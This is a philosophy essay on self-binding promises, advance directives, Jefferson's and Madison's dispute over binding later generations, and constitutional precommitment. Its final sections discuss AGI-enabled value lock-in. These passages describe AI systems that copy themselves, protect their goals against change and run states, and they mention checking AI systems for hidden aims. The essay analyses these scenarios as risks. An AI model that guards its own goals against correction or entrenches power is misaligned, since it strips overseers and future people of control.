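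He adds that if the young man's change of ideals amounts to his death, the marriage has ended and the woman is a widow, but the document requires the consent of a wife. A lawyer could avoid that problem by naming her in the document. It is harder to answer Beck's broader complaint that nobody who accepted Parfit's view could sincerely make a very long-term promise, including a promise never to revoke a document.

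### One person who has changed his mind

Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* replies to Parfit but doesn't discuss the Russian. She grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact unites a person over time, but thinks people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent. The two halves of a brain might disagree about what to do, but they share one body and must settle on one action before it can act. Careers, friendships and families take years, so anyone who pursues them has to identify with the person who will carry them on.

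She therefore compares a person to a state rather than a nation. Citizens form a state when they adopt a way of making decisions that counts as deciding for all of them. On this view, the husband could release his wife just as a new government can forgive a debt owed to the old one, even if it rejects everything the old one stood for.

Korsgaard also thinks it matters how someone changes. A person can become very different and remain the same agent if the change came from his own actions and choices, but a change that comes wholly from outside can break the continuity. If the landowner reasoned his way to a new view of property, he seems entitled to release his wife. His right to do so is less clear if comfort gradually wore down his ideals, though his own choices, such as accepting dinner invitations, contributed to that change too.

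Even if he can release her from the promise, she need not consent. She would no longer owe it to him to refuse, but the document still leaves the decision to her. If she still thinks the peasants should have the land, she can refuse for that reason. She would then be acting on her own socialism, and her husband could fairly complain that he had asked her to guard his ideals rather than impose her own.

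### Letting oneself off

A bachelor might vow to himself to give the land away. But he would both make and receive the promise, so it seems he could cancel it whenever he liked. Hobbes made a similar point about a sovereign, who is not bound by his own laws because he can repeal any that trouble him.

Schaab's *Binding Oneself* sets out the general argument, versions of which appear in Hobbes, Kant and Marcus Singer. If we had duties to ourselves, we could release ourselves from them. But nobody can have a duty he can release himself from. So we have no duties to ourselves.

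Kant did not accept this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, he held that one part of the mind binds another. The notes question whether binding oneself requires two parts, since a person can pinch herself without being two people.

Some philosophers deny that all duties to oneself can be waived. Perhaps agreeing to degrade oneself does not make it acceptable. That may be true of basic self-respect, but it gives little reason to think that vows cannot be waived, since people ought to be able to cancel them for good reasons.

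Others deny that a duty has to be inescapable. In *Paradoxical Obligations*, De Leeuw (2025) reports the philosopher Fruh's comparison to a locked door, which keeps someone in until she unlocks it, even if she has the key. Paul Schofield uses nearly the same picture to make the opposite point, that a prisoner who holds the key to her handcuffs is in a very different position from one who does not.

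Daniel Muñoz accepts that a duty one can waive at will gives no reason to comply, but he thinks it can still help explain why a sacrifice is optional. Suppose Amanda could save a stranger, Bert, only by crushing her own arm. If someone says that she has to, she can answer that it is her body and she is not willing. Her right would vanish if she chose to crush her arm, but it helps explain why she may refuse. Schaab finds this circular, because the right protects her only if she was already entitled not to waive it. Muñoz's proposal would also be of little use to the bachelor, since it makes sacrifices optional and the bachelor wants his vow to require one.

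Schofield's own solution is that people owe duties to themselves as they are at other times. Suppose someone wants to play video games today but will regret it in two months, when he has missed a deadline. His future self can demand that he work, and he cannot release himself from that duty today because he does not yet see things from that later point of view.

Schaab raises several difficulties. A person may reasonably accept painful surgery next month to avoid many smaller pains later, but it would usually be wrong to harm one person that much to spare others smaller harms. If duties to one's future selves resemble duties to other people, we need an explanation of why they are so much weaker. The future self also couldn't cancel the duty until the time for acting had passed. And what the future self wants may depend on what the present self does, since someone who works hard on a paper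 may stop caring about its deadline.

Schofield's solution gives conflicting answers in the Russian's case. The landowner may owe something to the young man, who is no longer there to release him, but the young man may also owe something to the landowner, who will demand the estate.

Yuliya Kanygina makes self-release harder, arguing that it resembles consent and works only if the person endorses it on reflection. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from a duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist who carefully decides that the possible discovery is worth the risk has. This condition handles temptation well, because wanting to stay online is not enough to cancel the worker's resolution. But a landowner who has thought about property for ten years easily meets it, so his vow would stop binding him just when his younger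 self needed it to.

Schaab thinks people can owe duties to themselves in a particular role. Someone may owe it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper, and his wish as a gamer to play cannot cancel that duty. Schaab argues for this by changing Schofield's example one step at a time. If a future self can bind me, he could presumably still bind me even if he could travel back in time to release me, or release me by telepathy. It should then make no difference if I also occupy the other point of view today.

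But the philosopher and the gamer are both still there, whereas the landowner made his vow as a socialist and is no longer one. Perhaps the vow ended with his socialism, or perhaps it still binds him and nobody can cancel it. If it still binds him, he is bound to his younger self, just as his wife may feel she is.

### Whose autonomy?

A person is autonomous if she runs her own life. Many philosophers think that removing someone's options makes her less autonomous, especially if she would have chosen those options. Pettigrew points out that at 1:05 the worker's app removes an option she would have chosen. This reduces her autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self, but if it belongs to the whole person, she may still be autonomous, because she has set a direction for her life that she will largely endorse.

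Pettigrew considers the view that a self can be autonomous at a particular time and a person can be autonomous over a lifetime. But this view leaves open which kind of autonomy matters more when they conflict, and he does not answer that question.

Looking at the whole life works well for the worker, who objects to the app for less than half an hour. It helps the young Russian much less, because he may spend more of his life as a landowner who resents the document than as a socialist.

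In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) argues that later selves have a right to pursue their own principles when their time comes. She bases this on Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate if they close off important options before the child can choose. The earlier self need not keep every option open. A young athlete may devote herself to sport, but she should also get an education so that she can live differently if her principles change.

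By this standard, the young Russian may give up a fortune, but he should not leave the landowner destitute or unable to take up another life. Viganò also holds that a later self with different principles may abandon an earlier self's plans. The document takes away that power where the land is concerned. The loss seems tolerable because the landowner could still pursue most of his other aims, though he might reply that caring for the estate *is* his aim.

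### A contented patient and her directive

People can also leave instructions for a time when they can no longer make certain decisions. Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik had described. She liked reading mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump around from day to day. She painted the same picture again and again, enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and struck Firlik as one of the happiest people he knew.

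Dworkin asks us to imagine a woman with Alzheimer's who, years earlier, when her mind was sound, signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed the disease. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Margo has *experiential interests* in things she enjoys, such as music and sandwiches. She also has *critical interests*, which concern what makes her life good as a whole. These might include having been a good mother, or not ending her life in a condition she considered degrading. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by such convictions. Margo can no longer form or revise them, so in his view she cannot revoke her earlier decision, and it still stands. Doctors might still treat her out of compassion, but Dworkin thinks this would violate her autonomy.

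Rebecca Dresser disagreed in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995). She argued that many people do not try to give their lives an overall shape. Someone who signs such a document may also know little about dementia, and cannot revise the instructions after learning what it is like. Dresser concluded that Margo's present interest in her pleasant life should count for more than Dworkin allows.

In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argued that Dworkin sets the standard for autonomy too high. Many patients in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's cannot survey their whole lives but still have values, in that they think some things are worth doing and do not merely want to do them. One of her examples is Dr. B, who had little interest in the games at his day-care center but was proud to take part in a researcher's project. Other people can help such a patient live by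 his values, even if he cannot work out how himself.

For Jaworska, the crucial question about Margo is whether she values her painting or only enjoys it. If she values it, she has a present outlook that deserves respect as her own. If she only enjoys it, Dworkin's argument applies more directly, though her enjoyment still counts.

Parfit's talk of successive selves does not help defend the directive. If Margo is a new self, the woman who signed had no more right to refuse antibiotics for her than for a stranger.

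A Dutch case depended on what a patient with advanced dementia said and did. The woman, who had Alzheimer's, had written that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to enter a home for people with dementia, and also that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times said it was too soon. In 2016, when she was 74, a doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. She moved to get up while the doctor was giving her the lethal drugs, and her family held her.

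A court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld that decision in April 2020. The Supreme Court held that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from someone who can no longer express her will because of advanced dementia, provided the other legal requirements are met. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, so the law would not allow a doctor to end the life of someone as contented as Margo. The doctor must also watch for behavior or remarks showing that the patient's condition is not the one her request describes.

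The ruling treats what such a patient says as evidence about her condition, not as a decision to cancel the request. That is reasonable if she no longer understands what she asked for. It is also easy to abuse, because people who want to carry out the request can dismiss almost any objection as a symptom.

### Asking to be overruled

Some people with bipolar disorder who have had manic episodes write instructions for future ones. During one, someone may feel wonderful, sleep little, spend her savings and refuse treatment. A *self-binding directive* asks doctors to treat her or admit her to hospital even if she objects at the time. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the Roman name for Odysseus.

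In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues published "Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder," a survey of British people with the condition. Of the 565 people who explained their views in writing, 463 (82 percent) supported self-binding directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected them. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Some who rejected the directives worried about human rights or said that what they thought during an episode was also valid.

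This is much better evidence of what patients want than a philosopher's guess. But participation was voluntary, and people in the middle of a severe episode were probably less likely to take part.

Dutch law has recognized self-binding directives since 2008, and the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act has governed them since 2020. The patient writes the directive with a clinician while she is able to make the decision. It states when compulsory care should begin, what it may include and how long it may last. A court must still authorize the care.

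Washington State lets people decide in advance whether they will be able to revoke a psychiatric directive while they lack capacity. If someone has given up that power and consented in advance to admission, a hospital can admit her over her objection for up to 14 days. The 14-day limit reduces the harm a mistake can do, and the patient will often soon be well enough to say whether she wants to keep the directive.

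### Why the landowner is harder to overrule

The cases differ in several ways that matter to anyone who has to decide whether to listen:

| | Person in a manic episode | Margo | The landowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can he or she make the decision now? | Often not | No | Yes |
| Will the earlier outlook return? | Usually | No | Perhaps never |
| Who else has a stake? | Family, sometimes creditors | Family and caregivers | The peasants |
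| Can he or she give reasons? | Often fluently | Barely, if at all | Yes |

Whether a later self can argue her case does not by itself determine whether overruling her is justified. It seems easier to justify overruling a manic patient than Margo, even though the manic patient may argue brilliantly and Margo may not argue at all. The manic patient has been through such episodes before and will probably be able to judge the result herself in a few weeks. Margo will never again hold the views on which she based her directive, and if the doctors follow it, she will lose a life she enjoys.

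Loss of capacity explains why someone else may have to decide, but it too leaves open whether that person should be guided by the earlier instructions or the present pleasures. Dworkin and Dresser agree that Margo cannot make the decision herself.

The landowner has kept his capacity, and his old outlook may never return, so the two best reasons for overruling a manic patient do not apply to him. His wife would therefore find it hard to claim that she was refusing for his own good. She has a stronger case if she refuses for the peasants' sake, particularly if they have already made plans because of the document. By contrast, if Nagel's risk-loving young man had made his wife promise never to let him take a dull, secure job, she should probably let him take it.

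Even if she refuses for the peasants' sake, she should hear her husband's reasons. He may say only that he has come to love the house, as the young man predicted he would. But if he says that families on a neighboring estate starved after a similar gift, she can find out whether that is true, and the young man would have wanted her to.

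## Binding descendants and institutions

The young Russian might also worry that the peasants' families will sell the land, and that a few rich buyers may own the whole estate again within two generations. Suppose he adds a clause that forbids the peasants and their descendants ever to sell. A century later, a great-granddaughter of one of the peasants wants to sell her fields and train as a doctor in Moscow.

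She can make complaints that the landowner could not. The landowner had once been the young man and had shared his ideals, and the young man expected to bear the burden of the document himself. She never held those ideals or agreed to anything. She also cannot bargain with him, because he died before she was born. People who live at the same time usually have to offer each other something in return for restrictions, but he could restrict her without giving up anything in return. On the other hand, her family has the land only because he gave it to them.

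### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought nobody had a natural right to restrict later generations in this way. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, he started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living." Usufruct is the right to use property and take what it produces without using it up. Jefferson argued that when a man dies, his land returns to society, and his heirs receive it under society's laws. If the man had a natural right to burden the land with debts, he could spend the produce of several later generations in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead.

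An heir may have to pay his father's debts because the law of their society requires it. But no higher society can impose such a law on successive generations, which Jefferson compared to independent nations.

Thomas Jefferson calculated how long a generation may bind itself. He first imagined that everyone was born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. In a real population people come of age and die every day, so he let a debt run until most of the adults alive at its start had died. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths to model a steady population with that many births a year. It would contain 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years.

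Jefferson denied that a generation must repay money its predecessors borrowed and squandered. In his example, Louis XV's generation borrows from Genoa on terms that charge no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝ percent a year forever. That rate roughly compensates the lender for forgoing 5 percent interest during the first 19 years. Jefferson also thought that constitutions and laws expired after 19 years, and that anyone who enforced them longer was using force without right.

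Jefferson did not think the power to repeal old laws was enough. He argued that a law that expires is easier to control than one that has to be repealed, because the people cannot all assemble, their representatives may be corrupt, and factions get in the way. The American constitution supports his point, because thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 percent of the country's population.

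Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, notes that writers on natural law had insisted on Jefferson's starting principle since at least the seventeenth century. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison questioned the conclusions Jefferson drew from it. He argued that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state, and that they owe something in return for any improvements by the dead that benefit them. A nation may also borrow to repel an invader, which helps people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to repay the loan. Madison's test for an inherited burden was whether the dead had also passed on benefits that outweighed it, and he admitted that few burdens would pass.

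By this test, the young Russian could ask something of the great-granddaughter in return for a mill or a drained marsh. He could ask much less for the soil itself, and her own ancestors had probably done most of the work of improving it.

Madison's other objections were mainly practical. A constitution that expired regularly would never gain the respect that comes with age, and the country might be left without a government. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them. People would fight over the new rules, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. He saw no way to avoid this except to treat people as consenting to existing laws unless they objected. Without this *tacit assent*, he thought, even majority rule would fail, because everyone who came of age would first have to agree to it expressly.

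Jefferson's scheme also depends on something like tacit assent. A woman who turns 21 the year after a law passes may live under it for 18 years without having voted on it. But tacit assent does little to justify binding the great-granddaughter, who objects openly.

The two men disagreed largely about who should have to act. Jefferson's rule requires a law's supporters to pass it again, while Madison's requires its opponents to repeal it. Madison seems right about property law in general, because so many plans depend on it. Jefferson's rule suits the ban on selling better, since few plans would collapse if the ban lapsed. Madison himself hoped legislators would keep Jefferson's principle in mind as a "salutary curb" on burdening their successors.

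### Ulysses and his rowers

Constitutions would be easier to defend if a people used them to bind itself. Spinoza compared a king under fixed laws to Ulysses, whose crew obeyed him by refusing his later orders. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by Jon Elster, quotes the comparison as an early version of the view, held by many writers, that constitutions are a form of self-binding. Elster had been sympathetic to this view himself, and suggested in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that an electorate might use periodic elections to protect itself from its own impulsiveness.

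Elster later changed his mind, and in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, which opens the 2000 book, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding, and he points out that Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also put wax in the rowers' ears.

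Landlords who control a parliament and expect their tenants to get the vote soon might require a two-thirds majority for any land tax. They might call this the nation's self-restraint, although they would mainly be restraining the tenants.

Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, argues that entrenching a principle usually settles a disagreement instead of guarding against weakness, so even people who adopt a constitution in good faith may not resemble Ulysses. His example is Bridget, who is torn between religious views. She chooses one, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key, telling him never to return it. Later her doubts return and she asks for it back. Bridget isn't drunk or enchanted, so if the friend refuses, he takes sides between two views that she held with equal seriousness. The Russian's wife is in much the same position as the friend.

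In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Kis (2009) sets out how Waldron applies this to politics. A later majority that wants to change the constitution may see the issue differently from the founders, and the founders' majority has no better claim to be the real voice of the people. If the worry is a brief panic, a rule that delays legislation would be enough. Judges also have to interpret abstract principles, whereas Ulysses gave his crew precise orders.

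Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can allow a convention to preempt the consent of later generations. According to Kis, Holmes answers that people cannot decide anything together until they settle how to decide, so founders who make the procedure hard to change help later generations govern themselves. Waldron replies that choosing a procedure, such as majority voting in parliament, is different from ruling out particular results, such as laws that restrict speech.

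Kis thinks calm people who disagree can have reason to bind themselves to a procedure that is more likely to produce correct decisions, so precommitment does not require anyone to be weak or confused. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, since representatives are a small minority who use their own judgment, yet Waldron supports such parliaments.

This explains why a generation might give a court power over its own laws. It is less clear why that generation should make the choice hard for the next one to reverse, since later people can also compare procedures, and with more experience of how the court has behaved. The fact that the founders adopted the court by a vote does not help justify binding their successors. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013), which defends precommitment, reports Waldron's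 objection that a people could also vote for undemocratic policies without making those policies democratic.

### Forming the people who will choose

The great-granddaughter can at least resent the ban on selling. If the young Russian could have formed her values, he could have prevented the resentment too. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others, including later generations. Later generations can usually rebel, but Lewis imagined a generation that understood heredity and psychology well enough to give its descendants whatever values it liked. He thought those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, even with wonderful machines, because their ancestors would have decided how they would use them.

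Lewis called the people with this power the Conditioners. He knew that parents and teachers have always formed values, but he thought this was legitimate if they were passing on a moral law that they also had to obey. He compared such parents and teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The Conditioners would no longer believe in any such law, and he compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for their own purposes.

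One reply is that nobody can bring up a child without forming her values. A small child has no settled view about kindness for her parents to consult, and if they teach her nothing, she will learn from her schoolmates. So the Conditioners cannot be wrong merely because they influence people. Planning someone's character also doesn't necessarily make her less free. If a woman learned that her parents had chosen an embryo likely to become generous, she could still think about whether to give money to a beggar. She also would not have existed if they had chosen a different embryo.

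The question is then how people form values, and Lewis's answer seems unsatisfactory. The nobleman who thought in 1700 that owning serfs was honorable could have sincerely taught this to his son as part of a code he obeyed himself. Lewis's distinction favors him over a parent today who doubts that there is any moral law but still teaches her daughter not to be cruel.

The nobleman's harm was limited because his descendants could meet serfs, read other people's arguments and change their minds. If he had given all his descendants a drug that made them incapable of pitying a serf, his sincerity would have been no excuse. Whether people can later examine and revise the values they were taught therefore seems more important than whether their teachers believed in those values.

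### Keeping the future open

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns of something like the nobleman's drug on a much larger scale. He calls it *lock-in*, a state in which one set of values governs for a very long time and people can hardly revise it. Rulers have often tried to fix their subjects' values, but rulers die and their successors disagree with them. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that can do almost any work people can, might remove this obstacle. A government could give its goals to such software and let it run the state. The software could copy itself onto new machines instead of aging, and it might protect its goals as the realistic self-modifying agents did. If the government also dominated the world, no rival could challenge its values.

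MacAskill thinks our present values probably contain serious mistakes, so he wants to keep options open. He favors free speech, political experiments and limits on any one country's population. Ideally, humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend centuries working out what a good society would be like before doing anything irreversible. He calls this the *long reflection*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a generation thinks its values are 60 percent likely to be right, and that reflection would raise this to 80 percent. A future governed by the right values is worth 1, and any other future is worth 0. Locking in present values is worth 0.6. Waiting to reflect first is worth 0.8(1 − *x*), where *x* is the chance that bad values take over before the reflection ends, so waiting is better if *x* is below 25 percent. A generation that is 95 percent sure of its values, and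 expects reflection to raise this only to 97 percent, should wait only if *x* is below about 2 percent. The most confident generations will therefore be the most tempted to lock in their values, whether or not those values are right.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) doubts that AGI would make values so stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly, and old software decays. He thinks a single power could impose its values everywhere only if one AI very quickly became more capable than the rest of the world combined, which he considers unlikely.

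However, software has advantages that a nation lacks. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AGI systems could use digital error correction to preserve complicated values, and that people might reset a system to an earlier state if its goals drifted. MacAskill also argues in "Persistent Path-Dependence" (2025) that institutions run by AGI could make early choices last.

Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedies could cause lock-in. An authority strong enough to limit the growth of nations and protect centuries of reflection might be strong enough to impose its own values permanently. He suspects that many people want such an authority because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition. He grants that MacAskill is less sure that he knows the best values. Hanson is also skeptical of the reflection, because he doubts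 that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

### If nobody chooses

Hanson worries that values are already drifting in a harmful direction. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024), he argues that competition used to correct bad cultural changes. Many small societies had different values, and those whose values served them badly tended to starve, lose wars or copy their neighbors. Now much of the world shares one culture, few societies fail outright, and values change quickly, so harmful changes can spread widely before anything stops them. Falling birth rates are one of his main examples.

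He mainly uses "harmful" to mean bad for a culture's ability to survive and grow. A change can be harmful in this sense without being morally worse. The nobleman's descendants might have been right about serfdom even if they had fewer children than families that kept serfs.

Competition could also become stronger again. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease.

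Competition might similarly change what digital minds value. If companies could copy and modify them freely, the minds that worked hardest might become the most common, whether they loved their work or were terrified of doing it badly. After many rounds of copying and modification, the minds making most of the decisions might want things that nobody had wanted at the start. Even if someone then stopped the competition, it would already have shaped the values of the people or programs choosing what to do next.

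Assadi thinks three things could prevent this: a world government, strong agreements between states, or weapons and defenses that make it easy for a community to ignore its rivals. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of appearing if the previous ones fail to. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its chance is at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. To get this below 1 percent, each of those 50 percent chances would have to be nearly 80 percent. The chance of an evolutionary future could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition.

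Recent history provides some evidence against the worry. For instance, many countries survive despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive. But he suggests that technology may have been changing too fast for competition to eliminate uncompetitive practices. If technology stops advancing, competition will have more time to eliminate them. He also leaves open how bad a future that no one chose would be, and warns that attempts to prevent it might create other dangers.

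Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral arguments. The proposal is meant to avoid both locking in present values and leaving the future to chance. One reason for it is that a seemingly small moral mistake could waste most of the future's potential value. For example, one theory holds that every additional happy life makes the world better, while another holds that a life does so only if it is happy enough. A future full of barely happy people could be excellent by the first theory and terrible by the second.

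People would hand over power only after good evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, reasoned well about philosophy and had succeeded with less important decisions. The systems would also have to be willing to change their values, unless they had strong reason to think they had already found the correct ones. That exception is risky because zealots also think they have such a reason. The designers would have to decide which changes in values count as reflection and which as corruption, and that decision would bind their descendants.

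### Binding successors to stay free

Preventing lock-in also means binding successors. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" because people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Suppose that in 2200 every adult in a devout nation wants to make its faith permanent, using technology that would leave their descendants unable to doubt it. A rule against lock-in would forbid this. The citizens could complain, as Bridget might, that people who won an earlier argument were denying them the choice.

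The best defense of the rule is that it would take one choice away from the citizens so that later people could still make their own. The citizens could practice their faith all their lives and teach it to their children, but they could not make it impossible for their grandchildren to leave. The rule is not neutral, because a faith that regards doubt as leading to damnation loses something important if people have to remain able to doubt. But the citizens would lose much less under the rule than their descendants would under a permanent faith.

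It is harder to say how firmly to entrench such a rule. Jefferson wanted France to declare in its constitution that no debt could run beyond 19 years. By his own argument, the declaration would expire after 19 years unless the next generation adopted it again. He could answer that the constitution would only record a natural right, which does not expire. But people who want to make their faith permanent might claim the same authority for their creed.

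A rule against lock-in that any generation can repeal protects people only until one generation wants to repeal it, but making repeal impossible would lock in the rule itself, along with any mistakes its authors made. A compromise would be to require two votes for repeal, at least 19 years apart, or more now that people live longer. Many of the adults who cast the first vote would be dead by the second, so no generation could easily remove the protection on its own.
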